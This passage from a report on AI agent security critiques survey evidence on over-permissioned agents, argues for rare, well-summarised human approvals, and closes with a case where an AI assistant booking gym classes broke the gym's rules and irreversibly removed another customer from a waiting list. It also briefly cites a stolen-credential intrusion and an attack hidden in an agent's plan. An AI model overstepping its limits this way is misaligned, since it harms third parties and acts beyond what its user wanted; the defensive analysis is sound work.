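- 17% of 61 is about 10 organisations.
- Together they make about 119 of 205, or 58%.

Teleport also reports that 35% of organisations had a confirmed AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one, a total of 59%. The close match suggests that the 76% and 17% figures include unconfirmed incidents. It also means that the 17% figure is probably based on about ten organisations.

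A gap this wide is very unlikely to be chance, even in a survey of this size, but it could have causes other than excess permissions. Organisations that use AI heavily probably give it more access and also have more incidents. The incident rate was 84% in financial services and 40% in retail, for example. Teleport says access predicted incidents better than industry or experience with AI did, but it shows no analysis that controls for these factors together.

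The order of events is also uncertain. A security leader whose AI system has just broken something will probably check its permissions and conclude that it had too many, while one whose system has caused no trouble may never have checked. The survey asked about permissions and incidents at the same time, so it cannot separate these cases from ones where the excessive permissions came first.

In Teleport's survey, organisations that were confident in their use of AI also had a higher incident rate, at 72% against 33% for the rest. Teleport doesn't claim that confidence causes incidents, and it is more likely that the confident organisations had used AI more.

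The survey is also only loosely related to stolen identities, because an "AI-related incident" could include an agent changing a setting by mistake, which was the respondents' greatest worry. The Hugging Face intrusion is stronger evidence for least privilege, because the cluster rejected some of the agents' requests that the stolen credentials did not cover.

### Approvals that become a habit

Asking a person to approve each action works badly when an agent takes many. South gives the example of an agent managing an advertising budget. One instruction to improve results could lead to hundreds of changes in a few seconds, and a person asked to approve them all would soon stop reading the requests.

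Suppose Petra's assistant takes 300 actions a day and each approval takes her ten seconds. Approving every action would take 50 minutes a day. If only 2% of the actions needed approval, she would spend one minute a day on six requests and would be more likely to notice a strange one.

To identify that 2%, South suggests that companies set rules in advance, such as a spending limit or a list of data the agent may use, and ask a person only about unusual requests. With a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, the request can go to the person's phone while the agent continues with other work. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with large numbers of autonomous agents, which is another reason to keep the requests rare.

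People may still answer approval requests carelessly even if they receive fewer of them. Ganesan says user studies will have to show whether people read the prompts properly. Even a careful reader may miss an attack, as with the harmless-looking plan in Zenity's test of Claude in Chrome. A summary on Petra's phone is useful only if it includes the important detail, such as the outside address that will receive the file.

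### Valid credentials and wrong actions

An agent with its own identity, a narrowly scoped token and a key stored in hardware can still do something its user never wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a case, reported by ABC News on August 10, in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym's rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal.

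Nobody had stolen a credential or planted an instruction. A stricter identity check would only have confirmed that it was the right agent, and it would confirm the same about an agent that follows planted text.

An identity's permissions can still limit the harm. If the booking system had let the agent change only its own user's bookings, the other customer would have kept their place on the list.
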